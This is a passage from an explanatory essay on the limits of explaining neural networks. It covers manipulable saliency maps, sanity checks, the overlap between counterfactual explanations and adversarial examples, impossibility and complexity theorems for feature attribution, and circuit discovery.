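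Explanations based on training images have the same weakness. Ghorbani and colleagues trained the last layer of a network to tell roses from sunflowers and listed the training images that most influenced each answer. After a deliberate change of eight steps to the input image, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five. For one image of a sunflower, the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network had become even more confident that the image showed a sunflower.

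Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a change can also make the map look like a chosen image. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map closely matched the map for a cat, and another so that its map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The network's labels all stayed the same, and its list of probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001.

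### Why the map moves when the output doesn't

A gradient map is a list of slopes, so it changes as fast as the slopes do, however little the output changes. Let δ be a small change to the input and H the table of second derivatives, which give the change in each slope as each input changes. Then:

change in output ≈ slopes · δ + ½ δ · Hδ

change in map ≈ Hδ

Someone can choose a δ for which the slopes cancel out, making the first term of the output's change zero. The second term contains δ twice, so it is very small when δ is small. The change in the map contains δ only once, so it can still be large if H is large.

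For example, the function f = x₁ + 50x₂² has slopes of 1 and 0 at the input (1, 0), so a gradient map gives x₂ no importance. If x₂ rises to 0.01, the output rises only from 1 to 1.005, but both slopes are now 1, so the map gives x₁ and x₂ equal importance.

Dombrowski and colleagues used this idea to prove a limit on how much the map can change. All the inputs that share one output form a surface, like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient always points straight across it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. If p and q are two nearby inputs on the surface and n is the direction of the gradient:

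‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

Here λ is the greatest curvature in the area, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. On a strongly curved surface, this route can be much longer than the straight line between p and q, so two nearly identical images can be far apart along it.

The number β describes how sharply the units switch on. The proof is for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

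softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

When β is large, softplus is almost identical to ReLU, and the limit becomes too loose to be useful. A ReLU network has flat surfaces that meet at the boundaries between linear regions, forming kinks where the curvature is infinite.

The limit also suggests a remedy: calculating the map with a small β without changing the network. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, but that of softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. With β at about 1, Dombrowski and colleagues recovered maps close to the originals from manipulated images. Manipulations aimed directly at the smoothed maps also had much less effect.

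SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with one layer, this gives the same result as softplus if the noise has the right distribution. In deeper networks the maps look similar, but SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 copies, while softplus needs one forward and one backward pass.

A smoothed map describes a smoother network than the one in use, so it is not strictly faithful to that network. But the exact slope may hold only over a tiny distance. For a larger change, such as making the panda's eye patches paler, the average slope over the surrounding area may be a better guide.

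Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient method still works, because each map correctly gives the slopes at its own image. If so, both panda maps could be faithful, and it would be a mistake to read either as an account of how the network handles pandas in general.

They also blame the number of inputs, using much the same arithmetic as the linear account of adversarial examples. For a single unit with output g(w · x), they calculate that a small change δ alters each pixel's score by a proportion of (w · δ) × g″/g′, which can grow with the number of pixels. But this proportion is the same for every pixel, and their maps are rescaled so that the scores add up to one, so a map of this unit wouldn't change at all. Changing the pattern takes at least two units that bend in different places. The maps of small CIFAR-10 images were harder to upset than those of ImageNet photographs, which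 gives some support to the broader claim that having more inputs makes maps easier to upset.

### Maps of scrambled networks

A map can be stable without being faithful to the network. An edge detector, for example, outlines the objects in a picture without using any network, and its output can look like a sensible explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues therefore tested whether maps depend on the network at all.

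One test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the resulting saliency maps with the originals. The other test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

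Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM scores coarse areas of the image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero when going back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map even when every weight in the network was random.

The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled, but the positive and negative scores were mixed up, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the picture can remain visible whatever the slopes are.

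Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images biased these tests. If a picture contains one object in the centre, a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to that object, in which case similar maps are correct. They joined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by only one of the two. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one, so its maps do depend on the network, at least on this task.

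Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, a method that returned pure noise would pass the scrambling test, because two noise maps have nothing in common. This favours gradient maps, since the gradients of deep ReLU networks can resemble noise. Second, scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and whatever the lower layers ignore still can't affect the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of images to see which parts the network needed, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods that had beaten it in the scrambling test.

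The point about lower layers can't explain why guided backpropagation's explanations barely changed when the whole network was random, though Yona and Greenfeld's point about single objects might. Failing the test on a suitable task is still a serious warning, but passing it means little because noise passes too.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Another way to avoid unstable slopes is to describe a change that would have altered the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed such counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. In their example, a bank rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. To generate an explanation like this, a program searches for the smallest change to the input that produces the other answer.

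The search for a counterfactual explanation is essentially the one Szegedy and colleagues used to alter photographs so that a network classified them as ostriches. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and limits on how much their solutions can differ. It is puzzling that the same calculation produces a helpful explanation of a loan decision but a baffling error on a photograph.

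Wachter and colleagues had noticed the overlap and gave two reasons for the difference. One was that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which spread a change over many pixels instead of concentrating it in a few. The other was that the altered images aren't realistic, so they don't describe a possible situation.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both. They cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel often produced a wrong label. This change is as concentrated as possible and sometimes visible, but it explains nothing. Altered images can also fool networks after being printed and photographed, so they are clearly possible.

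They answer that the difference lies in what the changed numbers mean, since income means something to the applicant but the redness of one pixel doesn't. They conclude that explaining deep networks requires finding meaningful quantities inside them. In their invented example from 2020, the explanation is that the network would have labelled a building a car if its hubcap neuron had been active at 0.87 instead of 0.32. If the recent findings about readable neurons hold up, researchers could now produce such explanations, though an activation they set by hand might never occur on a real image.

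Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that meaningful inputs can be adversarial too. For example, an applicant might trick a bank into granting a loan by falsely claiming to have two more pets, even though the number of pets is an input everyone understands. Freiesleben proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

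A classifier that never made mistakes would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The program could still find the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 9, but the result would really be a 9. Real image classifiers usually have adversarial examples because they are trained on only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the nearest image with a different label is likely to lie where they are unreliable.

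Freiesleben adds, as a smaller difference, that an attack still works if its change is slightly larger than necessary, but a counterfactual should be as close to the original as possible. Otherwise it might change an irrelevant feature, such as the applicant's gender, and make that feature look like a cause of the decision.

Freiesleben's rule is better at identifying attacks, but it requires a right answer, such as whether a picture shows a 3. Browne and Swift note that a decision about a loan creates a fact instead of predicting one, so there may be no independent truth to compare it with. Their own account is a better guide to what makes a change explanatory, and it covers the pets example. "You would have got the loan with two more pets" is a good explanation of a bad network, because it reveals that the bank's decisions depend on something they shouldn't.

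The small change to a panda image that makes a network label it a gibbon is an accurate counterfactual, and anyone can confirm it by rerunning the network on the changed image. It fails as an explanation only because nobody can describe the change in terms a person understands.

### The gradients of robust networks

The gradient map of an ordinary image classifier usually looks grainy. An adversarially trained network gives a cleaner map that tends to follow the object. With such a network, adjusting an image along the gradient to raise the score for a label can produce a recognisable picture of the object that label names.

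Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust without adversarial training by having it classify noisy copies of each image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse. They trained networks directly to have gradients that look meaningful, and the networks became harder to fool.

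But more robustness doesn't always improve the maps. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients look meaningful in moderately robust networks, but not in weakly or excessively robust ones. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found meaningful gradients even in networks trained to resist only very small input changes, so it is unclear how robust a network must be before its gradients look meaningful.

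Lunk, Garreau and colleagues explain why the maps become sparse, with most scores close to zero, in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026). In the linear account, the damage an attack can do grows with the sum of the sizes of the slopes, so a network must keep that sum small to resist attack. Penalizing such a sum tends to push many of its terms all the way to zero instead of shrinking them all evenly. Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of unlimited data and units and ever smaller attacks.

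Adversarial training produces cleaner gradient maps by changing the network, not by making the maps more faithful. A gradient map gives the exact slopes of whichever network it is computed from, so an ordinary network's grainy map is as accurate as a robust network's clean one. A bank or hospital therefore can't use the clean map to explain decisions that its ordinary network has already made.

A robust network might still be easier to explain faithfully. If it relies less on the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, an explanation in terms of visible features leaves out less. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) provide some evidence in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They removed the pixels that scored highest in each saliency map and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. A larger drop means the map gave high scores to pixels the network needed.

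| Images | Gradient, ordinary network | Gradient, robust network | Integrated gradients, ordinary network | Integrated gradients, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The robust networks did better in three of the six comparisons, equally well in one and slightly worse in two. Since the networks differ, part of each gap may reflect how well a network copes with missing pixels. In every row, switching from gradients to integrated gradients made more difference than adversarial training did.

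People's impressions changed much more. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. Agreement that a map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 for ordinary networks to 2.99 for robust ones, and trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08. Yet the robust networks were less accurate, for example 80.5% instead of 90.9% on CIFAR-10, so a cleaner map can evidently raise people's trust even when the network is less accurate.

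Adversarial training also had mixed effects on stability. The maps changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images. But the maps became less stable on all three datasets by a measure that compares the change in a map with the change in the network's output. Slightly blurring the network's internal activations during training restored some of this stability, and students liked the resulting maps best.

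### How attribution methods do in recent tests

Researchers have many ways to measure faithfulness, and they don't always agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them apply to explanations that pick out a few words of a text:

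- *Sufficiency* is the fall in the network's confidence when only those words remain. A small fall is good.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall when those words are deleted. A large fall is good.

Suppose a network gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive. Keeping only the word "excellent" leaves the chance at 90%, but so does deleting it, because the review also contains "superb". Keeping only "moving" lowers the chance to 50%, and deleting it lowers the chance to 70%. "Excellent" is therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, which tests a word on its own, while "moving" is better by comprehensiveness, which tests the review without the word. Both results are valid, because "excellent" is enough to produce the prediction and deleting "moving" changes it.

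Completeness is an even weaker guide when people use it as a test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that methods designed to satisfy it pass automatically. The two zeros for the exclusive-or network would get a perfect score.

Most of these tests also need a way to remove part of an input. Testers can replace pixels with black, a blur or noise, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice. The network may not have been trained on images with blacked-out patches, so its response to them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. Slopes measure the network's response to changes much smaller than those people care about, while hiding parts of an input produces cases unlike the training data. The paper proposes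 training the network on inputs with hidden parts so that the test cases resemble its training data, but this doesn't help with a network already in use.

Some evaluations avoid removing pixels by checking whether the highest-scoring ones lie on the object. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares fifteen attribution methods on nine measures, three of which are of this kind. These three test whether a map is plausible more than whether it is faithful. A faithful map for the network that recognised a cow by the grass would fail them because it would highlight the grass.

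Attribution scores only modestly predict the effects of direct interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the scores' correlation with the size of the effect was between 0.26 and 0.28, and they did not reliably correlate with its direction. The scores therefore gave some idea of which features mattered, but not of whether they pushed the output up or down.

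Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, compared five explanation methods on six image datasets and found that FastSHAP, a faster relative of SHAP, consistently did best. Their approach also lets users set how reliably the highlighted part of an image must preserve the network's answer, whatever the rest of the image contains, and then looks for a region that meets this standard. The guarantee covers only whether the region is sufficient, so the network might have given the same answer without it.

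The choice of measure matters in lending. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and those reasons must be accurate. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposal to choose these reasons with a version of SHAP, and found that the purpose and format of the notices justify some of the procedure's built-in choices but leave others open. Two lenders with the same network and applicant could therefore give different reasons, and each could cite a recognised measure of faithfulness in support.

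## What has been proved about the limits of explaining networks

Experiments on attribution methods test only particular methods and networks, so they can't show whether a better method would avoid the same faults. A proof can show whether every method of a certain kind has a fault. Researchers have proved that some explanations lack the information people want from them, and that others can take far too long to find. How much each result matters for real networks depends on its assumptions about the model and the question being asked.

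### Scores that can't show what happens nearby

An applicant who learns that a bank's network gave income a score of zero may conclude that a higher income wouldn't help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that no such inference is reliable for all networks if the attribution method meets two conditions:

- *Completeness*: as before, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which can also be an average over many inputs.
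- *Linearity*: if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, and people often cite this as a reason to trust them.

A model with one input shows what goes wrong. Let x be income on a scale from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant at 0.5. With one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(0.5) − f(0). Here are three networks with two hidden units each:

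A = 0.5 − 0.25 ReLU(x) + 1.25 ReLU(x − 0.4)

B = 0.5 + 0.25 ReLU(x) − 1.25 ReLU(x − 0.4)

C = −0.5 + 2.25 ReLU(x) − 1.25 ReLU(x − 0.4)

| Income | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Score for income** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

A higher income helps this applicant in A and hurts them in B, but the score is 0 in both. A and C give the same output for every income from 0.4 upwards, but their scores differ. The score depends on the output at the baseline, which is far from the applicant, and a network's output there can take any value without affecting its output near the applicant.

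Suppose a rule turns scores into answers, and for a score of 0 it gives the answer "a higher income helps" with probability t. The rule is right with probability t for A and 1 − t for B, so its worst success rates on the two kinds of network can't add up to more than 1, which a coin flip already achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features by adding up one such function per feature. Linearity then lets them treat each feature separately.

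The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions like A and B. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. Linear models don't, and for them these methods give the right answer. The result therefore requires nonlinearity, but the network can be very small and its inputs don't need to interact.

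"No better than guessing" describes the worst case, which A and B were built to be. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more typical models. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they proved that the sign of the score differs from that of the slope at least a quarter of the time under suitable baselines. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the methods to predict whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

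The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature. People rarely use a saliency map to find out whether one pixel should be brighter, so these tests are little evidence about whether a map highlights the right object. The results on tabular data are more worrying, because people do use those scores to judge what changing a single feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome. A score of zero doesn't guarantee that a feature has no effect, since Network A has a score of zero and a slope of 1.

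### Asking the network directly

The theorem does not apply to some narrower questions. For example, the gradient always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to changes in a feature, as long as the range of changes is small enough.

For larger changes, a person can run the network on changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. If it can, the limit on the output's rate of change means that the output will usually differ from its original value over a stretch about 0.02 wide, or two fifths of the range. Each random query has a 40% chance of landing in that stretch, so five queries will detect the effect about 92% of the time, with no false positives.

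Many more queries are needed if several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes about 20,000 queries to reach a detection rate over 90%. A computer can run that many quickly, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method won't work for a whole photograph. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has, though each query takes longer on a larger network.

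### Rankings that change with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When two features carry nearly the same information, a ranking that must put one above the other can't be both faithful to each network and stable under retraining. Suppose a bank records both annual income and monthly salary. One training run may produce a network that relies mostly on annual income, and another run an equally accurate network that relies mostly on monthly salary. A faithful ranking would have to reverse the order of the two features from one network to the other, so it would not be stable.

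The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. The result applies to any kind of model, including linear ones, so neither size nor nonlinearity causes the limit. A simple way to avoid the limit is to call the two features tied. The result also doesn't rule out explaining one particular network, since a faithful ranking of that network's features can exist even if retraining would reverse it.

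### Explanations that fix the answer

A sufficient reason has a more exact meaning than a score. It is a set of input features whose values guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other features take.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and also has either low debts or a guarantor. An applicant with all three gets the loan. To find the sufficient reasons, hold some features fixed and try every combination of the others:

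| Features held fixed | Combinations approved | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 3 of 4 | No |
| Low debts | 2 of 4 | No |
| Guarantor | 2 of 4 | No |
| High income, low debts | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| High income, guarantor | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Low debts, guarantor | 1 of 2 | No |

The approval has two smallest sufficient reasons, each containing two features. "You have a high income and low debts" fully explains it, and so does "you have a high income and a guarantor".

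The example also illustrates two related tasks. The first is to find the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Here that is a single feature, because the bank rejects any application without a high income. The second is to measure how strongly a feature influences the decision by counting the approved combinations. When income is high, the bank approves three quarters of the possible combinations of the other features.

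This can be done by hand for three features, but with 20 there are more than a million sets to consider, and each leaves up to a million combinations to try. The important question is whether there is a shortcut that avoids checking them all.

### Which models allow a shortcut

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of model with yes/no inputs and outputs: decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge; linear classifiers, which answer yes if a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold; and multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary ReLU networks.

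| Task | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the answer | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the combinations that give a yes | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

These terms describe how the work grows with the size of the model in the worst case:

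- *Polynomial time*: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, which is usually manageable.
- *NP-complete*: a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no method finds one in polynomial time in every case, assuming that P ≠ NP.
- *Σ₂ᵖ-complete*: even checking a proposed solution is hard. To check a sufficient reason for a network, a computer may have to rule out an exception among all the combinations of the other features.
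- *#P-complete*: the task is as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, which is believed to be harder still.

The shortcut for linear classifiers is to sort the features by how strongly each one supports the answer. Reversing the strongest features first gives the smallest change that alters the answer, and holding the strongest ones fixed gives the smallest sufficient reason. This works because each feature's support doesn't depend on the values of the others.

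Features in a network can interact, so one feature's support may depend on the others. On yes/no inputs, any function of a single feature is linear, so a model without interactions is a linear classifier. The first two tasks are therefore hard for networks because features interact. Size matters only when there are interactions, since the sorting method stays fast for a linear classifier with a million weights.

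A network can be this hard to explain because its units can act as logic gates. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". Someone could therefore build a network that outputs 1 only for a correct solution to a particular sudoku. Given a wrong grid, the smallest change that turns the output into 1 is the corrections that solve the puzzle. A method that could quickly find this kind of explanation for every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

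Some explanation problems are hard even for models that people consider clear. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a plain decision tree. But the conditions along a path through the tree, such as "red and a cylinder", are always a sufficient reason, so a reader can find one without any search, though it may not be the smallest. Counting is #P-complete even for linear classifiers, although a computer can approximate the count efficiently. Barceló and colleagues proved that no equally good approximation exists for networks, under standard assumptions.

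They also found that a few layers are enough to make these tasks hard. A finer analysis showed that the smallest-change task is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, but this result depends on limits on the precision of the weights and a further unproved assumption. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds that networks are also the hardest of the three to explain with statements like "the bank would have rejected you even if you had had a guarantor".

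### Searching for circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the tasks involved in finding circuits inside a network, such as finding the smallest set of units that reproduces the network's output on its own. They proved that many of these tasks are intractable, that they don't become easy when the network is shallow, and that even approximate solutions can be hard to find.

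An obvious approach is to remove parts one at a time for as long as the output stays the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy example to show how this can go wrong. Six parts each compute something from two inputs, and the output is the exclusive-or of all six:

- A computes x₂.
- B and C both compute x₁.
- D and E both compute "x₁ or x₂ but not both".
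- F always gives 0.

B and C cancel out, and so do D and E, so the output is simply x₂. Several circuits produce this output, and each is minimal in a different sense:

| Circuit | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Removing at least one particular part breaks it |
| A, B, C | Removing any single part breaks it |
| B, D | Removing any group of parts breaks it |
| A | No smaller circuit works |

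Someone who has reached a circuit with parts A, B and C can't remove any one of them alone, but removing B and C together would leave A, which is a perfect circuit by itself. Testing the parts separately is misleading because they interact.

Adolfi and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find a circuit of the first kind, which has the weakest guarantee. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, so a million parts require about 20 checks. But as the example shows, most of the parts in such a circuit may be unnecessary.

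Hadad and colleagues also searched for circuits in small trained image classifiers, and required a proof that each circuit's output stays close to the network's for every image within a small distance. They compared these with circuits tested only on sample images:

| Images | Sampled: time | Sampled: size | Sampled: faithful nearby | Proved: time | Proved: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 seconds | 16.5 | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 19.2 |
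| MNIST digits | 0.31 seconds | 12.6 | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 seconds | 28.9 | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 29.6 |

Size means the number of neurons for MNIST and the number of image filters for the others. Most of the sampled circuits failed on some nearby image, just as a good account of how a network recognises pandas can fail on an altered image of a panda. The proved circuits are all faithful throughout the region, yet on average they have at most about three more parts than the sampled ones. So a guarantee can require a great deal of computing without making the explanation much longer, at least for networks this small. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current proof tools are too limited for state-of-the-art models.

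One of their methods searches for the smallest possible circuit and includes an NP-complete step. Modern solvers can often handle such steps, and in some runs the method showed that a circuit was as small as possible. However, a proof about one circuit doesn't guarantee that the search would find the same circuit again. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one popular method finds markedly different circuits in transformers when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour.

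### When combining simple models makes them hard

An ensemble, such as a random forest of decision trees, combines the votes of several models into one answer. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) used ensembles in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* to find out whether hardness comes from the individual models or from combining them. They studied five tasks: the three in the table by Barceló and colleagues, checking a given sufficient reason, and calculating Shapley values.

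All five problems are hard in the worst case, even when every model in the ensemble has a small fixed size. With linear classifiers, two are enough to make finding the smallest change hard, and five are enough to make finding the smallest sufficient reason hard. To see why two are enough, consider the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13. Each input controls whether one of these numbers is included in a total. One classifier answers yes if the total is at least 16, and the other if it is at most 16, so both answer yes only if the total is exactly 16, as with 3 and 13. If no numbers are selected at the start, finding a change that makes both classifiers answer yes means finding numbers that add up to the target. This is easy for four numbers but NP-complete in general. It is also easy if all the numbers are small, so this example of hardness depends on weights with many digits.

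Either classifier is easy to explain by itself, at any size. Combining them by a vote makes the result hard to explain because the vote makes the inputs interact, not because of size. This comparison closely resembles the test philosophers apply when they add one property to a transparent model.

Ensembles of decision trees are easier to explain. For a fixed number of trees, every task except finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time, though the computation can grow as the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. Three trees with ten leaves each have 1,000 combinations of leaves, while 20 such trees have 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones.

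### Averages that are easier than single cases

A sufficient reason must hold without exception, which can make it very long. A common alternative is to require only that the answer stays the same with a certain probability, such as 95%, when the other features vary. This is more useful, but adding a true fact can make such an explanation worse. Take an applicant with a high income, high debts and a guarantor, under the same loan rule as before. If only the high income is known, the probability of approval is 75%. Adding the high debts lowers it to 50%, and then adding the guarantor raises it to 100%. As a result, removing features one at a time may stop at a set that still contains unnecessary ones.

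In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved that this problem disappears when the probability is averaged over all inputs. In the loan example, the average is the chance that two random applicants who share the fixed features get the same decision. It is 81% if they have the same income level and 88% if they also have the same level of debt. Adding a feature never lowers the average, so removing features one at a time does lead to a set with no unnecessary ones. Over a fixed dataset, finding such a set takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. For a single input, the same task is NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles.

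A similar contrast holds for the smallest set of features whose change reverses the answer. If the features are independent, a simple search can find a set that, averaged over a dataset, is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. For a single input, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any limit on how much larger its set is than the smallest one, unless P = NP.

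Surprisingly, the general question is easier to answer than the particular one, but its answer may be less useful. A rejected applicant wants to know what decided their application, not which features usually matter. The method can also give uninformative answers for images. If no two photographs in the dataset share the same value for some pixel, fixing that pixel picks out a single photograph and therefore a single output. The pixel then counts as a sufficient reason even if it has no effect on the network's output.

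### From the worst case to trained networks

A hardness proof shows that no fast method works for every network, but not that the networks people train are among the difficult ones. Barceló and colleagues themselves call for an analysis less focused on the worst case. There is no obvious reason for gradient descent to produce a network that encodes a hard sudoku. Hanin and Rolnick found that ordinary networks have far fewer linear regions than they could have, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that trained networks may be easier to explain than the worst case.

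Approximate answers can also take much less computation than exact ones. Someone can estimate how often the network's answer stays the same when a set of features is held fixed by filling in the other features at random 1,000 times and running the network on each version. The estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate, however large the network is. This is consistent with the result that networks have no good approximation for counting, which concerns accuracy relative to the size of the count. If one combination in a billion gives a different answer, as may happen with adversarial examples, 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it.

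An explanation that a computer can find quickly may still be too large for people to use. For a linear classifier with 100,000 features, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason, but that reason may contain tens of thousands of features. For a fragile image classifier, a strict sufficient reason must hold even if an attacker chooses all the other pixels, so it may have to include most of the picture.

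People can explain a particular network without a method that works for every network. Researchers at ARC, for example, explained their ten-parameter network without one.

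## Whether accuracy has to be paid for in explainability

ARC's ten-parameter network is easy to explain partly because its task is so simple. The networks people rely on are much larger because larger networks usually give better answers. The argument from expressiveness, set out at the beginning, shows that gaining this accuracy means losing explainability only if no explanation short enough for a person to grasp can be faithful enough to be worth having. The argument did not include that premise.

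Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched a model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model on some inputs, and it is wrong on those inputs. Rudin concludes that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

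### What a shorter account gives up

Researchers who study automatic summaries of documents know a similar problem. The more a summary condenses the original, the more often it contains sentences that the original doesn't support. Some philosophers treat the explanation of networks in the same way, as a search for the account with the lowest cost:

cost = mismatch with the model + λ × length of the account

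Here λ is the amount of mismatch a reader would accept to make the account one step shorter. Take the bank that approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and also has either low debts or a guarantor. There are eight possible kinds of applicant. If all eight are equally common, three accounts of the bank's rule compare as follows:

| Account | Conditions | Mismatch | Cost if λ = 0.05 | Cost if λ = 0.1 |
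|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank approves nobody | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| The bank approves anyone with a high income | 1 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| The full rule | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The full rule suits a patient reader better, and the single condition suits a hurried one. Only the full rule is right about every applicant, as Rudin's argument predicts. The single condition is wrong about applicants with a high income, high debts and no guarantor. If only one applicant in 50 is like that, it is right 98% of the time, but the applicants it gets wrong are the most likely to ask why the bank rejected them.

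The argument works against any account that predicts the model's answer on every input, but an explanation doesn't have to do that. A sufficient reason such as "you have a high income and low debts" covers only applicants who meet both conditions, so it is simpler than the full rule without being wrong about any applicant.

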